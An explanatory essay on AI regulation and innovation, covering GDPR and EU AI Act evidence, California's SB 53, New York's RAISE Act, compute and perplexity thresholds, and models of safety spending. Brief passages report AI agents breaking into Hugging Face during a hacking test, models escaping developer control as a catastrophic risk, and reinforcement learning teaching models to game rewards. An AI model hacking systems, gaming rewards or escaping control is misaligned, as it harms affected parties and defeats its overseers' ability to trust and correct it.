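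The fall in the number of deals is a more reliable estimate than the fall in deal size, because a few enormous deals pushed American venture funding to a record in 2018. Those deals could have widened the gap in deal size even if nothing had changed in Europe. If both percentages applied to the same set of companies, total funding would have halved relative to the United States (0.824 × 0.604 ≈ 0.50). The study covers only four months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it. Because the result is relative, any deal that moved from Europe to the United States counts twice, as a loss for Europe and a gain for the United States.

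Later research suggests that the damage was more than a temporary pause. Jia, Jin and Wagman found in follow-up work that investment fell more when the lead investor was far from the company, perhaps because distant investors find it harder to judge whether a start-up complies. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the drop in new apps was probably the greater loss. But the GDPR covered any app with European users, wherever its developer lived, so the researchers had no unaffected group of apps for comparison.

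The AI Act resembles the GDPR in its worldwide reach and large fines, and both laws put fixed costs on small companies. But the AI Act may have a smaller effect on venture deals than the GDPR did, because most AI start-ups will not sell a high-risk system and the Act's duties take effect in stages. The GDPR applied to almost every company that handled personal data, all on the same day.

### The estimate of 2 percent

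Tomić and Dragičević reach a very different conclusion about European regulation in general. The United States spends a larger share of its national income on research and development than the EU does, and the gap grew from 0.82 percentage points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023. They used data on 33 countries over 19 years to estimate how much of this gap various differences between the two economies could explain.

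| Factor | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Fewer high-tech industries | 48% |
| Less public research spending | 34% |
| Less venture capital | 12% |
| Smaller effective market | 8% |
| Stricter regulation | 1.7% |

The shares add up to about 155 percent because the factors overlap, so none of them measures the effect of one cause alone. The figure for regulation, usually rounded to 2 percent, has a margin of error from −4.0 to 9.7 percent.

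The 1.7 percent figure is based on an OECD index of product market rules across the whole economy, which covers matters such as state ownership and barriers to starting a business. It does not measure the effect of the GDPR or the AI Act. A country could pass a very strict AI law without changing its score on the index much.

Even if the index did capture technology rules, a small share of the research gap could represent a large loss for young companies. Suppose young technology ventures in the EU spend €10 billion a year on research and a new rule cuts this by a fifth. The €2 billion loss would be disastrous for many of them, but it would equal only about 0.012 percent of the EU's national income of about €17 trillion, or less than 1 percent of the research gap. Jia, Jin and Wagman could therefore be right about venture deals while Tomić and Dragičević are right that regulation explains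 little of the overall difference. However, the top of Tomić and Dragičević's margin of error would be worth about €23 billion a year, which is a substantial amount.

Their patent evidence is less convincing. After the GDPR, European patents on computer security and encryption grew by 23 percent, compared with 47 percent for American ones. When they counted only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, European patents grew by 71 percent and American ones by 44 percent. They treat this as a sign of higher quality, but it could equally reflect more international collaboration. A privacy law also creates customers for encryption, so these patents are a poor measure of harm to companies that depend on personal data.

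European AI patents grew by 98 percent between the 2016–20 average and 2021, compared with 79 percent for American patents and 102 percent for those in the rest of the world. But the Commission only proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it did not become law until three years later. The comparison therefore cannot measure the effect of the Act's duties, though it may show that the proposal did not deter inventors.

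Tomić and Dragičević also argue against a brain drain, because more American inventors work on patents for European applicants than European inventors do for American applicants. But their data record where inventors live, not where they come from. A French engineer who moves to California and joins an American company counts as an American inventor, so the comparison cannot identify Europeans who have left.

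Comparing Europe with the United States is also difficult because the Act covers any company whose AI reaches users in the EU, including the leading American developers. If the Act slowed research equally in both places, the comparison would show no effect. A better test would compare companies within Europe that make similar software, some for high-risk uses and some for uses that the Act barely regulates.

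### Does the Act pay for safety work?

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle problems such as bias, privacy and safety. More than 120 of them found that companies gave this work less priority than building and launching products. Staff reported that telling managers the law required the work, or soon would, was one of the more effective ways to get money and people for it. They cited both the GDPR and the AI Act, and the argument worked even before the rules took effect. It worked best in companies that already had a legal department used to dealing with regulators.

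This supports the defenders' claim that rules create demand for safety work, though the review gives no basis for estimating how much. Most of the studies are based on interviews, typically with about 27 people, and report what staff said about budgets rather than what companies spent. Only about a dozen of the 161 studies address this point directly. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, which must itself comply with the Act.

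The money pays for both safety research and compliance work. Since about 2023, more companies have routinely tested their systems for bias, and some have built databases of failures that users report. These databases can reveal harms nobody knew about, so they count as safety research. Running a standard bias test on one more product is compliance work, although it may still protect the people the product affects.

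Some of the spending achieves neither. Staff in several studies feared that their work was becoming box-ticking. In finance, recruitment and health care, companies sometimes formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. In one study, developers ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then chose among the results to justify the model. Deng and colleagues call the general danger "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and documents that leave its products unchanged. They recommend that regulators ask companies to show what they did about the risks they found, because that requirement is harder to meet with paperwork alone.

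The duties on the most powerful general-purpose models are the most likely to make developers pay for new knowledge. Nobody has a settled method for finding every dangerous ability in such a model, so a developer that takes its duty to evaluate the model seriously has to do some research. However, Deng and colleagues found few studies of generative AI, and they list the leading laboratories among the places researchers most need to study.

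The 2026 amendments also removed an obstacle to safety research. To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a developer usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which the GDPR normally forbids companies to process. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The amendments extend it to other developers and to organisations that use AI, under strict safeguards. The new ban on sexual images of children also permits lawful tests of whether a system can produce them. Safety rules can block research on the harm they are meant to prevent, as the recombinant DNA guidelines once did. These exceptions help avoid that problem at almost no cost to the public.

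### American costs and the "Regulation Sacrifice"

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, published Nagrath's critique. Its affiliate, the Center for Data Innovation, produced the €31 billion estimate. Nagrath worries that the Act will hold back American companies and help China catch up. American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones receive 0.03 percent, so American companies will pay most of the compliance costs.

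Nagrath is also worried about fines, which can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. For Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, that would be about $19.7 billion, more than the roughly $13 billion a year its AI business was bringing in. But the 7 percent limit applies only to prohibited practices, which a company can avoid. For most other breaches the limit is 3 percent, or about $8.5 billion for Microsoft. A fine that large could still lead a cautious company to keep a minor product out of Europe.

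The argument about China is weaker. American companies pay more under the Act because they sell more in Europe, and those sales also help fund their research. A large American company can spread a fixed cost over most of the European market, so the same cost would weigh much more heavily on a Chinese rival trying to enter it.

Abiri disputes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the article's name for the premise that countries must give up safety rules to win a technological race. Abiri argues, in part, that a lead in AI does not last. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. If rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safety rules gains little time and keeps the added danger.

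Abiri also argues that good rules slow companies down much less than critics claim, but the evidence is uneven. IBM reported that common standards for recording the origin of data cut its time for clearing outside data by 58 percent. But IBM sells software for managing AI risks, and it adopted those standards voluntarily. Abiri also points out that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, which weakens the claim that it is an unregulated rival. Yet in one of Abiri's examples, the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. If a lead in AI lasts only months, a six-month wait is a serious disadvantage, and a government that wants such a review has to justify it by the harm it prevents.

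## American rules for the most capable AI models

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, but California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful models. Both apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and their main duties fall on companies with high revenue. These thresholds spare small developers, but they can also influence research, because a developer may be able to stay below the computing limit by changing how it trains its models.

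### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law divides developers into two tiers.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
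| Who | Has trained a frontier model, or started to | The same, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Before releasing a frontier model | Publish basic facts, such as its intended uses | Also summarise the risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part |
| Safety plan | None required | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year |
| Models used inside the company | No regular reports | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
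| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The same |

A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

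SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own safety plan, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, for example for not following its plan. The law sets no minimum level of safety, and no one needs permission to train or sell a model. A cautious company that writes a demanding plan therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. That is a reasonable response to the Collingridge dilemma if the published reports contain enough detail to learn from, but companies are allowed to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive information from them.

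According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators loosened the bill in response to opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold.

### New York's RAISE Act and the federal challenge

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, it uses thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires large developers to publish their safety plans. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3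 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The version legislators passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. SB 53's definition of training compute does not mention the operations used to train the larger model, so a distilled model could be very capable and still fall below California's threshold.

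Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a client note from the law firm Skadden, records that Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome. The order cannot itself overturn a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

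California has continued to legislate despite this pressure. On 7 December 2026 its legislators introduced two more AI bills, SB 27 and AB 1. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports both in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026). A federal law could still replace the state rules, and companies have to allow for that. SB 53 partly prepares for this by letting the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting.

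### Capable models below the compute threshold

Legislators chose training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Compute is a good proxy for capability only while more capable models need more compute to train.

In early 2025, developers expected their largest models to pass the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations soon. Willison (2025) reproduced a note in which Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model, but that future models would be much bigger. However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), presented the company's internal measurements and disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including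 some that had advanced the state of the art.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figure covers all stages of training. One participant points out that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's very largest models exceeded the threshold. Even so, Anthropic could release a highly capable model without California requiring a transparency report on it, because that rule applies only to frontier models, not to every model a frontier developer makes.

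A fixed compute threshold becomes more lenient every year because training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, a model that took 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train would take only 10²⁶ two years later, which is exactly the threshold. A fixed threshold also gives laboratories a reason to research efficient training, although they already have a much stronger one because chips are expensive.

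Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at the same level. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because Anthropic trains more efficiently. But training costs rise roughly in line with compute, so the lower threshold would also cover developers with about a tenth of the budget. Those with less than $500 million in revenue would face only the lighter duties.

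In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. McCandlish also said that the 10²⁶ threshold had kept this incident outside the rules. A lower threshold might not have made it reportable in California, because most of SB 53's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the one for models that deceive their developer excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to bring out.

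California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. But only the legislature can change them, because it removed a power that would have let the attorney general make some adjustments by regulation. NIH, by contrast, could revise its recombinant DNA guidelines several times a year, which would suit a threshold that becomes outdated this quickly.

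### French firms just below 50 employees

Economists have measured how an older size threshold affects innovation. French labour law places extra duties on firms that reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, studies patents by firms on either side of this threshold.

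Larger firms are generally more likely to patent, but Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found a sharp dip among firms with just under 50 employees. They also studied how firms reacted when demand grew in their export markets for reasons outside their control. Firms normally patented more, but those just below the threshold increased their patenting much less. This second test is more persuasive because a comparison by size could reflect other differences between the firms.

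They then fitted an economic model to the data and estimated that the rules had about the same effect as a 2.5 percent tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4 percent. The 5.4 percent figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the dip below the threshold is visible in the data.

The loss was almost entirely in incremental inventions, which later patents rarely cited. Suppose passing 50 employees costs a firm 10. An improvement that earns 6 but requires two more workers would be worth making for a firm with 30 or 200 employees, but not for one with 49. An invention that earns 100 is worth making at any size. Firms near the threshold therefore give up small improvements but keep pursuing large ones.

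SB 53's revenue threshold probably has a weaker effect. A young AI company that expects its sales to triple will not hold them at $499 million to avoid writing a safety plan. The compute threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer chooses the size of each training run. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could cut the run by a tenth and lose little capability, while one planning ten times as much would have to give up the project. As in France, any distortion should mainly affect modest projects near the threshold. There is no good evidence yet that a developer has cut a training run for this reason.

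### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

If compute is a poor measure of capability, a rule could instead use a measure of what a model has learned. A language model's first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

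where *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, and so on for all *n* tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using this score for shared safety standards. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed level until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit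 should be.

OpenAI also published its own scores, which had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. These are log-perplexities, since perplexity cannot be less than 1. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct token rose from about 37 percent to more than 45 percent. According to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects important new abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50 percent.

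The scores have recently fallen much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, estimates a decline of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the old pace but less than eight months at the new one, so a limit would soon begin to bind.

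Different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, because the laboratories split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, the one that splits it into 150 tokens scores 0.80 and the one that splits it into 200 scores 0.60. Davidmanheim warns that this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test. That test would presumably also have to correct for differences in how models split text.

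### Why a perplexity limit could favour reinforcement learning

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's proposal and considers loss a far better measure of capability than training compute. Kaplan still objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that laboratories can manipulate it, and that a limit on it would encourage more reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

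OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A laboratory that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models by moving chips and researchers to this later stage.

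That could be a more dangerous way to make progress, because a model trained on rewards may learn to earn them in ways its developers did not intend. Kaplan's evidence that reinforcement learning makes models behave worse is only suggestive. Mowshowitz is more confident that it does, and doubts that the available tests measure the problem well. SB 53 avoids this distortion because its count of operations includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A perplexity limit would need a second limit on overall capability to avoid it.

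Manipulation is a more serious problem if laboratories do not trust one another. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice such a crude trick but might miss a subtler one. To check, they would need access to a laboratory's training data and methods.

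Larsen and colleagues also worry that laboratories could keep discovering better training methods during the limit without using them at full scale. If a laboratory later broke the agreement, or the limit was lifted, it could catch up very quickly. They would therefore also restrict research into better pretraining methods. That would directly stop some capabilities research, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit alone would be better than nothing because it would provide more time.

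The proposal could bring more money into safety research, because a laboratory that wanted to pass the limit would have a commercial reason to fund the work needed to lift it. The strength of that reason depends on whether the limit would lift for the whole industry at once or for each laboratory separately, which remains unsettled. Pachocki refers to "our ability" to understand and monitor AI, which suggests a milestone for the whole industry. Each laboratory might then wait for another to pay for the breakthrough. Kaplan describes laboratories passing the limit when their own ability is good enough, which would reward laboratories that did the work themselves.

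### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared standards that would limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits would be voluntary unless a government adopted them. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

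Amodei's plan would require developers of the most advanced models to assess their risks, admit outside evaluators and have their models tested independently. The government could block training it considered too dangerous. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up cannot, and fixed compliance costs have favoured large companies in other industries.

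The waiting period would have the opposite effect, because it would mainly delay the leaders, and smaller rivals could use the time to catch up. If a laboratory takes 180 days to develop each new model and would otherwise use it at once to start on the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half. The delay would be shorter if staff could continue with older models. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against compulsory testing without an exemption for small companies than against the wait.

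Amodei's side can also argue that a laboratory that stopped to test its models would lose ground to competitors that did not, so even a laboratory that wanted to be careful has reason to want a rule for everyone. That argument is consistent with self-interest, but it does not depend on trusting Anthropic's motives. The details of a bill would be more informative, particularly who writes the tests, who pays for them and which companies are exempt.

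SB 53 protects small developers in two ways. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the revenue threshold directs compliance towards the largest companies. The law also counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the compute threshold, so a start-up does not come under the law by adapting someone else's giant model.

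These exemptions are risky because a small company's model could do as much harm as a large one's. SB 53 states that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. More efficient training shortens the time until then. The LessWrong discussion makes a similar point about proposed international agreements, many of which rely on monitoring large clusters of chips.

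Some people would rather fund safety research than regulate. Frazier, for example, argued that research should come before rules. Public money can support studies that no company would fund, without adding to a start-up's costs. SB 53 provides some support of this kind by creating a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. But outside researchers also need to know what a company's models can do and what has gone wrong with them, and a grant does not oblige the company to tell them. Funding and disclosure rules therefore work better together than alone.

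### Which rules raise safety spending?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026) models an AI provider and the firms that build on its system, which helps to compare rules with subsidies. The firms might be competing travel agencies that use the AI as a chatbot. Accidents, such as giving a customer bad legal advice, cost the firms money. The provider chooses how much to spend on making the AI safer, then bargains with each firm over the fee for using it. Each firm then decides how much extra safety training to add.

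Each additional round of training prevents fewer accidents than the last. In a simple version with invented numbers, accidents cost a firm 100 ÷ *s*, where *s* is the total level of safety, and each unit of safety the firm adds costs 1. The firm's combined cost is lowest when *s* is 10, so if the provider has supplied 4 units, the firm adds 6. Suppose the AI saves the firm 18 before subtracting the cost of accidents, safety spending and the provider's fee. In the table, the provider supplies 4 units unless a rule changes that.

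| Rule | Total safety | Accident cost + firm's safety spending | Left for the firm and the provider's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 2 |
| Products must reach 8 | 10 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 2 |
| Products must reach 20 | 20 | 5 + 16 = 21 | −3 |
| Provider must supply 7 | 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 5 |
| Provider must supply 12 | 12 | 8.3 + 0 = 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Fines double the cost of accidents | 14.1 | 14.1 + 10.1 = 24.3 | −6.3 |
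| Subsidy pays half of the firm's safety spending | 14.1 | 7.1 + 5.1 = 12.1 | 5.9 |

A minimum of 8 would change nothing because firms already exceed it. A minimum of 20 would double the current safety level of 10, but the firm would lose money even if the provider charged no fee, so it would stop using AI. A minimum would raise safety spending only if it were above 10 and still left a profit for the firm and the provider to share.

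Requiring the provider to contribute more improves safety only when it must supply more than the 10 units that firms would have chosen anyway. Below that level, firms offset the increase. When the provider's contribution rises from 4 to 7, for example, each firm cuts its own by 3 and the final product is no safer. The provider will also leave the market if its fees no longer cover the cost of meeting the requirement.

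Fines and subsidies both raise safety to 14.1 in this example. The fines make AI unprofitable for the firm, while the subsidy leaves it better off at the taxpayer's expense. In the full model, the provider would cut its own contribution somewhat if firms were subsidized, so the public would pay for some safety work that the provider would otherwise have done.

There is a good case for subsidising the provider when it does most of the safety work. Its spending helps every firm, but bargaining over fees gives it only part of the benefit, so it may spend too little. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately. A government could tax the industry and pass the money to the provider. The firms themselves, by contrast, often spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits, because each wants an advantage over its rivals.

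The result that a minimum standard never lowers safety spending depends on the model's assumptions about the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, a weak safety rule could reduce safety spending. The newer model is more realistic because it allows for competition and bargaining, but no one has tested either model against companies' actual budgets.

The model also deals only with frequent, fairly small accidents that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency quickly learns what a bad chatbot costs and can adjust its spending. But the developer of an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon may see no losses for years and then be unable to pay for the damage. Market incentives are therefore much weaker for the risks that SB 53 covers.
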